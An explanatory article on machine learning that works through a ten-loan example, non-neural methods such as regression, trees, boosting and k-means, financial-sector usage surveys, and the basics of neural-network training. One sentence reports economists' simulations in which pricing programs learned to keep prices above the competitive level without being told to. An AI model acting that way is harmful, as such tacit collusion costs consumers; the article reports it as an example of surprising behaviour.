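# Machine Learning, Neural Networks and Emergent Behaviour

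## What machine learning is, and how it differs from databases and statistics

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to data. A person supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match them. The rules for the task come from this procedure, whereas in ordinary programming a person works them out and writes them down. Spam filters, card-fraud alerts, speech recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude all depend on machine learning.

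### How the terms nest

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broader term than machine learning. *What is deep learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes AI as the effort to automate intellectual tasks that people normally do. This definition doesn't require learning, and until the 1980s most AI textbooks left learning out. A classical chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers chose, so it doesn't improve with play. Expert systems, which boomed in the 1980s, used large stores of if-then rules that engineers wrote after questioning specialists. Hand-written rules suited tidy, logical problems, but nobody managed to write the rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence. The National Academies describe the field as then turning from interviewing experts to examining data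 for patterns.

Machine learning is the part of AI that works from data in this way. Neural networks are one family among its many methods. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a non-linear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). The name comes from neurobiology, though Deep Learning with Python says there is no evidence that brains learn anything like the way these networks do. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, often tens or hundreds. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are deep networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

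Language models are one kind of machine learning, and most machine-learning methods have nothing to do with them. People who say "AI" often mean only language models, which makes it hard to tell how much a claim about AI covers.

### What counts as learning

The most widely quoted definition of machine learning is by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and is reproduced in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*. It says that a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with experience E. For a fraud detector, T is labelling card transactions as honest or fraudulent, P might be the share it labels correctly, and E is a file of past transactions for which the bank has since learned the correct label.

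The definition does not require understanding, and it excludes a lot of useful software. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction* gives the example of an online shop that runs on the same business logic, however many orders it processes, until its developers change the code. Only the developers have learned anything in the meantime. A person also has to choose P. A bank that counts a missed fraud as ten times worse than a false alarm will get a different detector from a bank that counts them equally, even if both start from the same file.

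### One table of loans, treated four ways

Suppose a bank has kept records of ten past loans. The figures are invented.

| Loan | Borrower's income | Late payments in the year before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,000 | 0 | repaid |
| 2 | $26,000 | 3 | defaulted |
| 3 | $28,000 | 1 | repaid |
| 4 | $35,000 | 4 | defaulted |
| 5 | $41,000 | 0 | repaid |
| 6 | $48,000 | 2 | repaid |
| 7 | $55,000 | 3 | defaulted |
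| 8 | $64,000 | 1 | defaulted |
| 9 | $72,000 | 0 | repaid |
| 10 | $90,000 | 2 | repaid |

A loan officer might write a rule by hand to refuse anyone who earns less than $30,000. The officer would choose both the column and the cut-off without using the table, perhaps from experience or prejudice. The rule gets five of these ten loans wrong. It turns away borrowers 1 and 3, who repaid, and accepts 4, 7 and 8, who did not.

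A database query, by contrast, returns the stored rows that match conditions a person has chosen. If someone asks for every borrower who earned under $30,000 and defaulted, the system returns loan 2. That answer is exactly right, but it concerns a loan that is already over. A query can't retrieve the outcome of an eleventh applicant's loan, because that loan has no outcome yet.

A statistical summary condenses the table. Four of the ten loans ended in default. The defaulters had made 2.75 late payments on average and the others 0.83, while average incomes were much closer, at $45,000 and about $50,000. An analyst chose which averages to take, and the rest was arithmetic. The summary contains no rule for granting loans, though the analyst could now write one. A careful statistician would first ask how easily the gap in late payments could arise by chance among ten people.

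To fit a model, a programmer specifies the form of the rule, which here is to predict default if the applicant has made *t* or more late payments, but leaves the value of *t* open. A program then tries each value and counts the mistakes. The rule makes three mistakes when *t* is 1, three when it is 2, one when it is 3 and three when it is 4, so the program keeps 3. The same search on income finds no cut-off that makes fewer than four mistakes. The number 3 came from the data, but people still made many of the decisions, including which columns to record, what form of rule to allow, and that refusing a good customer counts as heavily as lending to a bad one.

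The fitted rule in this example is a *model*, a function that turns an input (the number of late payments) into an output (the predicted outcome). The threshold *t* is its only *parameter*, a number that training sets. The count of mistakes is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and *training* is the search for parameter values that lower it. Large neural networks differ from this model mainly in size. Some have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Deep Learning with Python*, and it would be impossible to try every combination of values. Training therefore starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

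The one remaining mistake in the table is borrower 8, who defaulted after a single late payment. A program allowed more complex rules could remove it by predicting default for anyone with three or more late payments *or* an income of exactly $64,000. The loss would drop to zero, but the rule would be worse, because the next applicant who earned $64,000 would be refused a loan for no reason. This is called *overfitting*, which means that the model has fitted coincidences in its examples along with the pattern. The bank wants *generalisation*, meaning success on cases outside the training data. To measure it, developers hold back some cases as *test data* and try the finished model on them.

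Mitchell (1999), in *Machine Learning and Data Mining*, describes a program that used the medical records of 9,714 pregnant women, with 215 features for each, to learn who was likely to need an emergency Caesarean. Of all the women, 7% needed one. One rule the program found picks out women with no previous vaginal delivery, an abnormal second-trimester ultrasound and a baby in an abnormal position at admission. In the training data, 26 of the 41 women who matched the rule had emergency Caesareans (63%), and in the test data 12 of 20 did (60%). If the rule had only fitted chance patterns in the training data, the rate in the test data would have fallen towards 7%. The pattern is therefore very probably real, although 20 women are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

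The loans and the births are both cases of *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the right answer. In *unsupervised learning* the examples have no answers, and the program searches for structure in them, such as groups of similar customers. In *reinforcement learning* the program takes actions and receives a score for the results, but nobody tells it the correct action. Next-word prediction is close to supervised learning, except that the right answer is the next word in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This lets developers train language models on enormous amounts of writing.

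### Why storage is not learning, and where data mining fits

Machine learning deals with cases that are not in the records, and a database alone cannot answer questions about those, however large it is. Mitchell's definition, read strictly, seems to include databases if the task is only to look up recorded cases. For example, if the task is to report whether a past customer defaulted, each new record raises the share of such questions that the database answers correctly, so its performance improves with experience. A learning method also needs a way to use old cases to predict new ones. This can be simple. A program that keeps every past loan and copies the outcome of the most similar one counts as a learning method, because its measure of similarity applies to any new applicant.

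Databases and machine learning meet in *data mining*, the search for patterns in large stores of records. Researchers also call the field *knowledge discovery in databases*, a name that dates from a 1989 workshop. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, use that name for the whole process, from selecting and cleaning the data to interpreting the results, and "data mining" for the one step in which an algorithm extracts patterns. The goal, in their words, is to find "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". They require the process to involve some search or inference, and they explicitly exclude computing an average. By that standard, the fourth treatment of the loan table is data mining, but the third is not.

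Fayyad and colleagues also separate verification, where a system only checks the user's hypothesis, from discovery, where it finds patterns that nobody proposed. A query about borrowers who earn under $30,000 is verification, because the user supplied the idea that income matters.

Each parent field supplies something that the others lack. Database research supplies ways of handling more records than fit in a computer's memory, machine learning supplies most of the search algorithms, and statistics mainly contributes a warning about chance patterns. There are more than 1.6 million ways to choose three features out of 215, and in a search that wide some combinations will line up with the outcome by luck alone. Statisticians call careless searching of this kind "data dredging", and the test set in Mitchell's example is meant to guard against it.

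### Statistics and machine learning: Breiman's two cultures

Machine learning is harder to separate from statistics than from databases because it shares so many methods with statistics. Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, appears in the textbooks of both fields. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, as quoted in the University of Toronto's *Machine Learning Basics* (2018), calls machine learning a form of applied statistics that puts more weight on estimating complicated functions by computer and less on proving confidence intervals (ranges that express how uncertain an estimate is). *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes the fields more sharply. It compares machine learning's relation to statistics with medicine's relation to chemistry, on the grounds that machine learning deals with datasets too large and complex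 for classical analysis and progresses more by experiment than by theory.

The statistician Leo Breiman looked for the difference between statistics and machine learning in what people want from their data. According to Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, he was bothered in the 1990s by how differently statisticians and computer scientists worked. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) describes nature as a black box that takes inputs *x* and produces outcomes *y*. An analyst may want to predict future outcomes or to learn how the box connects *x* to *y*.

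In what Breiman calls the data modelling culture, the analyst assumes a form for the inside of the box, for example

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ + random noise,

estimates the coefficients *b* from the data, and reads conclusions off them. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the inside as unknown. It looks for any function *f*(*x*) that predicts *y* well, and judges it by its accuracy on test data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which had most of its members outside statistics. Given the loan table, a data modeller would ask how much each late payment adds to the risk of default, and how sure one can be of that. An algorithmic modeller would ask which function gets the most new applicants right.

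Breiman complained that conclusions from a data model are about the model, and hold for nature only if the model resembles it. He cites a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The study fitted a linear equation to salaries, with gender and 25 measures of academic performance as inputs, and the coefficient for gender was statistically significant. People took this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had asked whether a linear equation suited the data. He contrasts this with his own project from the 1970s, which aimed to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra (measurements of the fragments that a molecule breaks into). He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and kept 5,000 for testing. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. When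 he described the method to a statistician friend, the friend first asked what the model for the data was.

Even when a pattern predicts well, anyone who means to act on it needs to know something about what produces it. Mitchell points out that records may show fewer complications among women who give birth at home than among those who give birth in hospital. A program could use that pattern to predict complications quite accurately. But it would be a mistake to conclude that sending a woman home lowers her risk, since women at high risk may choose hospitals.

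The two cultures have drawn closer since 2001, according to the overview *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (2026), but researchers still use the division. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning in science, classes linear and logistic regression as inference, and neural networks as prediction, along with boosting and bagging, two ways of combining many simpler models. Breiman also argued that accurate models generally have to be complex and hard to understand. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disagrees, arguing that 25 years of experience have shown this to be untrue in general, and recommends interpretable models for prediction.

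Neither of these classifications puts neural networks in a class of their own. Breiman grouped them with decision trees, and he gave an F for interpretability to his own favourite method, the random forest, which takes a vote among many trees. A claim now common in writing about AI is that neural networks, unlike the rest of machine learning, have emergent behaviour, meaning roughly behaviour of the whole that nobody put into the parts, and that this behaviour is non-linear and hard to predict or control. The bank's cut-off of three late payments is a poor test of this claim. Anyone can work out beforehand what that rule will do with any applicant, but it is about the simplest model there is, and comparing it with the largest networks ever built doesn't show how neural networks differ from other methods in general.

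## Learning methods that use no neural network

The bank's cut-off of three late payments is a model with one parameter. Most methods that use no neural network can produce far more complicated rules, and some popular ones combine hundreds or thousands of smaller models into one. The methods differ mainly in the form of rule they allow and in how a program searches for the best rule of that form.

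### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression is the oldest of these methods. Astronomers were fitting orbits with its loss function in the early 1800s. Its prediction is the weighted sum from Breiman's data modelling culture, *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ, without the random noise. The usual loss is the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and true values. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero in every direction. That condition amounts to a set of ordinary linear equations, which a computer can solve directly. With a single input the solution is

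*b*₁ = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²  and  *b*₀ = *ȳ* − *b*₁*x̄*,

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are averages.

In the table of ten loans, let *x* be the number of late payments, and let *y* be 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid. The average of *x* is 1.6 and the average of *y* is 0.4. In the formula for *b*₁, the numerator is 4.6 and the denominator is 18.4, so *b*₁ is 0.25 and *b*₀ is 0. Each late payment therefore adds 25 percentage points to the predicted risk of default. The model predicts a risk of 50% for a borrower with two late payments, but an impossible 125% for a borrower with five.

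Logistic regression avoids this by passing the same sum through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ))

The loss for logistic regression is −Σ[*yᵢ* log *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *pᵢ*)], which grows very large when the model gives the actual outcome a probability near zero. No formula gives the coefficients, so a program starts from a guess and improves it until the loss stops falling. On the loan table, this gives *b*₀ = −3.23 and *b*₁ = 1.58. The predicted risk of default is 4% with no late payments, 16% with one, 48% with two, 82% with three and 99% with five. Each late payment multiplies the odds of default, *p*/(1 − *p*), by about 4.9.

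In both methods, each input moves the sum in one direction, by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs. If late payments matter more for people on low incomes, the model can't represent this unless someone suspects it and adds a column for the product of late payments and income.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbours method extends the idea of copying the most similar past loan to a vote among the *k* most similar ones. It has no coefficients. The usual measure of similarity is ordinary distance, √((*x*₁ − *z*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *z*₂)² + …), with one term for each column.

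An applicant earns $58,000 and has made two late payments. If the table records income in dollars, the nearest case is loan 7, which is $3,000 away and ended in default. Its difference of one late payment adds almost nothing to that distance. If the table records income in tens of thousands of dollars, the nearest case is loan 6, which was repaid, at a distance of 1.00 against 1.04 for loan 7. With *k* = 1, the prediction therefore depends on the unit used for income. With *k* = 3, the neighbours are loans 6, 7 and 8 in either unit, and two of those three defaulted.

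A person has to choose both the scale and *k*. The method also works badly with hundreds of columns, because most cases then lie at about the same distance from one another.

### Decision trees

To build a decision tree, like the one Breiman used to detect chlorine, a program tries every possible yes-or-no question on every column and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is

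*G* = 1 − Σ *pₖ*²,

where *pₖ* is the share of the group with outcome *k*. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. It is 0 when all outcomes are the same, and with two outcomes its maximum is 0.5.

Suppose borrower 10 had made three late payments instead of two, and had defaulted. Five of the ten loans are now defaults, so the impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Splitting at three late payments puts four defaulters on one side, with an impurity of 0. The other side has one defaulter and five people who repaid, with an impurity of 1 − (1/6)² − (5/6)² ≈ 0.28. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17. Splitting on the loan officer's question, whether the applicant earns less than $30,000, would have reduced the impurity only to 0.48.

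The program then treats each group as a new table and repeats the search. The group of four is already uniform. In the group of six, asking whether income is above $56,000 and whether there were any late payments isolates borrower 8, the remaining defaulter. The tree now makes no mistakes on the ten loans, but it has overfitted to borrower 8. To prevent overfitting, developers limit the depth of the tree or require a minimum number of cases in each final group. If the program had stopped after one question, it would have predicted a risk of one in six for the group of six.

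The search looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a less promising question. Altering a few loans in the data can also change the first question, and then every question below it may change too.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

A random forest makes use of this instability. A program builds many trees, each on its own random sample of the cases, and averages their predictions or takes a vote. To make a sample of ten loans, the program draws ten times from the table and puts each loan back after drawing it, so some loans appear more than once and about a third don't appear. At each split, it considers only a random selection of the columns.

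The reason for the second source of randomness lies in the formula for the variance of an average. If the prediction of each tree varies by *σ*² from sample to sample, and any two trees have correlation *ρ*, the average of *B* trees varies by

*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*B*.

Adding trees shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone. Restricting the columns makes the trees less alike, which lowers *ρ*.

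Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. With the same ten loans, five of them defaults, a program might start by predicting a risk of 0.5 for everyone. The error is then +0.5 for each defaulter and −0.5 for each of the others. If each tree may contain only one question, the first tree again splits at three late payments and predicts the average error on each side, which is +0.5 for the four defaulters on one side and −0.33 for the other six borrowers. Adding these to the starting value gives risks of 1 and 0.17. Those four defaulters now have no error, the five people who repaid have an error of −0.17 each, and borrower 8, the fifth defaulter, has an error of +0.83. The second tree fits these new errors. Borrower 8's error is by far the largest, so the best question is now whether income is above $56,000.

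In symbols, the model after *m* trees is

*Fₘ*(*x*) = *Fₘ*₋₁(*x*) + *ν hₘ*(*x*),

where *hₘ* is the new tree and *ν* is a fraction such as 0.1. The example used *ν* = 1. Smaller steps need more trees but usually generalise better. The word "gradient" refers to the slope of the loss. With squared loss the slope is proportional to the error, and with other losses the program fits each tree to the slope instead. Since later trees chase whatever errors remain, including accidents like borrower 8, developers usually check the model on held-back cases and stop adding trees when it no longer improves.

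### Kernel machines

Suppose a drug works at doses between 3 and 7 milligrams and fails above and below that range. No single cut-off on the dose *d* separates success from failure. With an added column for *d*², the rule can be written as *d*² − 10*d* + 21 < 0. The left side is a weighted sum of the two columns plus a constant, so a method limited to straight boundaries can now separate the two outcomes.

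Kernel machines apply this trick on a very large scale. A table with 1,000 columns has 500,500 squares and products of pairs, and computing them all for every case would be slow. But many linear methods can be rewritten to use the data only through inner products, sums of the form *x*·*z* = *x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂ + … for pairs of cases. A *kernel* is a function that computes the inner product of two cases in the enlarged table without building that table. For squares and products, it is *K*(*x*, *z*) = (*x*·*z*)². The popular Gaussian kernel, *K*(*x*, *z*) = exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *z*‖²), is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for distant ones. It corresponds to a table with infinitely many columns.

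The fitted model has the form

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *αᵢ K*(*xᵢ*, *x*),

so each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases. In the best-known kernel machine, the support vector machine, training looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes and charges a penalty for cases on the wrong side. Most of the weights *αᵢ* then usually come out as zero, and only cases near the boundary or on the wrong side of it count. People choose the kernel, the value of *γ* and the size of the penalty.

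### Clusters and association rules

Unlike the methods so far, k-means is unsupervised. A person chooses a number *k*, and the method divides the cases into *k* groups, aiming to minimise the total squared distance from each case to the centre of its group. A program starts with *k* centres, often placed at random, and assigns each case to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cases and reassigns every case to the nearest centre, repeating these two steps until nothing changes.

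No step can increase the total, so the procedure always stops, but it can stop at a poor grouping. Suppose a courier firm wants to divide four customers into two groups, and they live at the corners of a rectangle 4 km long and 1 km wide. The best grouping pairs the customers at each short end, for a total of 1. But if the starting centres happen to be the midpoints of the long sides, the program assigns each centre the two customers on its side. Their average position is that same midpoint, so the centres don't move, and the procedure stops with a total of 16 and the customers in each group 4 km apart. The usual remedy is to run the program from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total, which makes a poor grouping less likely but doesn't rule it out.

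Association rules come from work on databases, and the standard example is the shopping basket. Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 baskets, of which 200 contain bread, 100 contain butter and 80 contain both. Three numbers describe the rule "if bread, then butter":

- *Support* is the share of all baskets that contain both, 80/1,000 = 8%.
- *Confidence* is the share of bread baskets that also contain butter, 80/200 = 40%.
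- *Lift* is the confidence divided by the share of all baskets that contain butter, 40%/10% = 4.

If people bought bread and butter independently, about 20 baskets would contain both, so 80 is four times the expected number. Confidence can mislead without lift. A rule "if bread, then milk" with a confidence of 60% looks stronger than the butter rule, but if 60% of all baskets contain milk, its lift is 1 and knowing that a basket contains bread doesn't help predict whether it contains milk.

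A database query could check this one rule, but finding rules that nobody has proposed means searching a huge number of candidates. A shop with 10,000 products has almost 50 million possible pairs and far more triples. The Apriori algorithm narrows the search because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. It first counts single products and discards those below a minimum support. If 200 products survive, only 19,900 pairs remain, and the algorithm builds triples only from the pairs that meet the same minimum.

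### How much people use these methods

Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. It made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, came second with 10%, followed closely by random forests and decision trees. Firms also reported using linear models, k-means and nearest neighbours. In answers to a separate question, foundation models, large networks that serve many different tasks, made up 17% of uses.

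There is less evidence from the rest of Europe, but it supports the same conclusion. ECB Banking Supervision, the part of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, reports that banks mainly use models based on decision trees for both credit scoring and fraud detection. Its findings come from workshops with only 13 banks, and it warns against applying them to the whole sector. The European Banking Authority found in a spring 2024 questionnaire, described in its *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, that most EU banks used regression analysis and decision trees, alongside neural networks and language processing.

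The balance in Britain has since shifted a long way. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounts for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported in the fourth British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Generative systems run on neural networks, so methods without them can make up at most 44%, and probably less, because some of the remaining systems will also use neural networks.

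The number of non-neural systems in use can hold steady even as their share falls. In 2024 the median firm had nine uses of AI and expected 21 within three years. A firm that went from nine systems, all non-neural, to 21, of which 44% were non-neural, would still have about nine non-neural systems. The 56% figure is also weighted towards large institutions, since ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the systems reported. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses.

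Surveys of this kind can also miss the simplest methods. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) excluded plain linear regression from its definition of machine learning, so a lender that used nothing else would have counted as a non-user. Finance also suits tree-based methods, because so much of its data comes in tables. Gradient-boosted trees remain strong on this kind of data, although *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that deep learning has caught up when developers tune and combine several networks.

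### Why many of them are comparatively predictable

In a typical credit model, people have chosen every input. Each input is a column with a name and a meaning, and a column that isn't in the table can't affect the result directly. This gives the developers a fair idea of what the model could be responding to. Their control weakens as the method gets better at combining columns. Boosted trees may use interactions between a dozen columns that nobody thought of, and a Gaussian kernel works with more combinations than anyone could list. A developer can also train a random forest on the raw pixels of an image, in which case no single column means much.

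A credit model also does only one thing. It takes in an income and a number of late payments and returns a risk. With only two inputs, a tester can try the whole range. But this narrow scope comes from the task people give the model, and a neural network that only scores loans has the same limitation. The results of k-means and association mining have no fixed use, since a person decides afterwards what to do with the groups or rules. A program with a narrow task can also behave in surprising ways. In economists' simulations, pricing programs that only update a table of numbers have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to.

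Some of the methods have a further advantage, which is mathematical. A loss *L* is *convex* if, for any two settings *a* and *b* of the parameters and any *t* between 0 and 1,

*L*(*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*) ≤ *tL*(*a*) + (1 − *t*)*L*(*b*).

The straight line between any two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. A program that keeps going downhill on a convex loss therefore can't get stuck in a valley that is higher than another one. If the inequality is strict whenever *a* and *b* differ and *t* lies strictly between 0 and 1, there is at most one lowest point. Two teams that minimise the same loss on the same data will then end up with the same model, whatever values they start from.

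The losses of linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines are all convex, but linear and logistic regression can still lack a single best solution. If a table lists income in dollars and again in cents, infinitely many pairs of coefficients give identical predictions. Logistic regression also has no best solution when the inputs separate the outcomes perfectly. In the original loan table, only borrower 8 prevents this. Among the other borrowers, everyone with three or more late payments defaulted and nobody else did, so without borrower 8 the loss would keep falling however large *b*₁ became. A small penalty on large coefficients fixes both problems.

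| Method | Same model every time from the same data? | Can a person follow a prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | Yes, apart from the two exceptions above | Yes, with few columns |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes, apart from ties | Yes, by looking up the neighbours |
| Single decision tree | Yes, apart from ties | Yes, if the tree is small |
| Random forest | No, it depends on random draws | No |
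| Gradient boosting | Only in versions without random sampling | No |
| Support vector machine | Yes, for a given kernel and penalty | Rarely |
| k-means | No, it depends on the starting centres | Yes |
| Association rules | Yes, for given minimum values | Yes, one rule at a time |

Developers can make a random forest repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. But a different seed would have given a different forest, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. A strictly convex loss avoids this arbitrary choice because only one solution minimises it. That solution is still only the best one of its form for one set of data, so a straight line can be the unique solution and yet predict an impossible 125% risk of default.

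A model can be reproducible and still be hard to understand. A person can follow a single decision tree with three questions, but not a forest of thousands of trees, even though each one is equally simple. Kernel machines have a single best solution but are still hard to interpret, and some versions also *grok*, meaning that they suddenly succeed on unseen cases long after they have fitted the training cases. In the 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI used some method to explain their models. The most popular was feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their overall contribution to the predictions. Such summaries are useful, but they don't let a person trace a decision step by step.

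How well a firm understands its models also depends on who built them. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers.

### Failures they share with all machine learning

None of these advantages protects a model from bad data. If the bank had always followed its loan officer's rule and refused everyone earning under $30,000, loans 1, 2 and 3 would not be in the table. A model fitted to the other seven would have no evidence about people on low incomes, but it would still return a risk for them. A fraud detector has a similar problem, because its training file marks as fraud only the cases that somebody caught. Leaving out a sensitive column such as ethnicity may not help much if the table includes postcodes, because a model can partly infer ethnicity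 from them. The Bank of England's 2022 survey of firms found that the top risks to consumers concerned biased or unrepresentative data, and in 2024 four of the five risks that firms rated highest were about data.

Accidental correlations become likely when a dataset has many columns and few rows. In a table of ten loans, a column of coin flips has a 1 in 512 chance of lining up perfectly with default and repayment, in one direction or the other. With 1,000 such columns, the chance that at least one lines up is about 86%, and a decision tree would split on that column first. Test data exposes this kind of accident, but it doesn't protect against relying on a pattern like the low rate of complications in home births, which would break down if doctors started sending high-risk women home.

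Test data also usually comes from the same period as the training data, and the world may change afterwards. If wages and prices double, an income of $56,000 no longer means what it did. How a model then fails depends on its form. A tree puts an applicant who earns $900,000 in the same group as one who earns $90,000, the highest income in its training data, whereas linear regression extends its line indefinitely. The training data contains no evidence for either prediction. Published comparisons of methods often exclude this problem by design. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, in part by requiring that a random split into training and test cases suit the task. They left data that shifts over time for later work.

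Retraining on new records helps, but the records can be slow to arrive. The bank won't know until 2031 whether a five-year loan it makes in 2026 has been repaid in full. Until then, somebody has to watch for signs that the model is drifting. Lewis Silkin notes that firms in the 2026 survey widely reported human approval and review before deployment, but that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common.

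## How neural networks learn

A neural network consists of many small models, each of which closely resembles linear or logistic regression and, on its own, can do no more than those methods. Joined together, they can represent far more complicated rules, but the network is no longer guaranteed to have a single best solution.

### One unit, and a problem it can't solve

The small models are the network's units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function *g*:

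output = *g*(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ)

The weights and the constant *b*, called the bias, are parameters. If *g* is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, the unit is logistic regression. Many networks use a simpler function, max(0, *z*), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A *layer* is a group of units that receive the same inputs but have their own weights. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and every layer before the last is a *hidden* layer.

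The function *g* has to be non-linear. In the strict sense, a function *f* is *linear* if, for any inputs *x* and *y* and any number *c*,

*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)  and  *f*(*cx*) = *c f*(*x*).

Machine-learning researchers also use "linear" for a linear function plus a constant, like the weighted sum in linear regression. In this looser sense, adding a given amount to an input always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the input's starting value. Every other function is non-linear, including simple, predictable ones such as squaring a number.

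Some very simple rules are beyond any linear function. Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end, and is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. Computer scientists call this rule "exclusive or", or XOR. Let *a* and *b* be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A linear rule would need a sum *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* that is positive when the lamp is on and zero or negative when it is off. The four cases require that

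- with both switches down, *c* ≤ 0;
- with only the first up, *w*₁ + *c* > 0;
- with only the second up, *w*₂ + *c* > 0;
- with both up, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0, but adding the first and the last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such rule exists. Logistic regression fails too, because its S-shaped curve rises whenever the sum does, so a cut-off on the probability is also a cut-off on the sum.

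XOR became the best-known example of what simple networks can't do. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a study of such limits in 1969, and its results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Two hidden units are enough

A network with one hidden layer of two units solves the problem:

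*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the switches that are up. The second stays at 0 unless both are up, and then it cancels the count. Without the two max functions, the output would be (*a* + *b*) − 2(*a* + *b* − 1) = 2 − *a* − *b*, which is linear and gives 2 when both switches are down. Extra layers wouldn't help, since a linear function of linear functions is still linear.

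Other models can also represent non-linear functions. A decision tree can test whether the first switch is up and then, on either branch, test the second. This tree gets all four cases right, and it is non-linear because its output jumps from one value to another. The usual search might have trouble finding it, because splitting on either switch first leaves each group half on and half off, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Even linear regression can get all four cases right if a person adds a column for the product *ab*, because *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is exactly the right answer.

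A single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. This theorem, which dates from 1989, guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them.

### Forward pass, backward pass

The lamp network has eight parameters: two weights and a bias in each hidden unit, and two weights in the output. A training program gives them random starting values. If both hidden units started with the same weights, they would receive the same corrections at every step and stay identical.

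The program then repeats a cycle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass runs an example through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to it.

Suppose training has reached the solution above except for one weight, so the output is still *h*₁ − *h*₂. With both switches up, the forward pass gives *h*₁ = 2, *h*₂ = 1 and an output of 1. The correct output is 0, so the squared loss is 1. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. The weight on *h*₁ multiplies a value of 2, so the slope for that weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The slope for the weight on *h*₂ is 2 × 1 = 2. Raising *h*₁ a little would raise the output by the same amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to *h*₁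 is 2. Raising *h*₂ would lower the output by the same amount, so the slope for *h*₂ is −2. The program uses these last two slopes to compute the slopes for the weights and biases inside the hidden units.

*Backpropagation* calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting from the output, and reuses each layer's results in the layer before it. Calculating all the slopes this way takes a few times as much computation as a forward pass. Changing the parameters one by one and measuring the loss would take a separate forward pass for each, which is impractical with billions of parameters.

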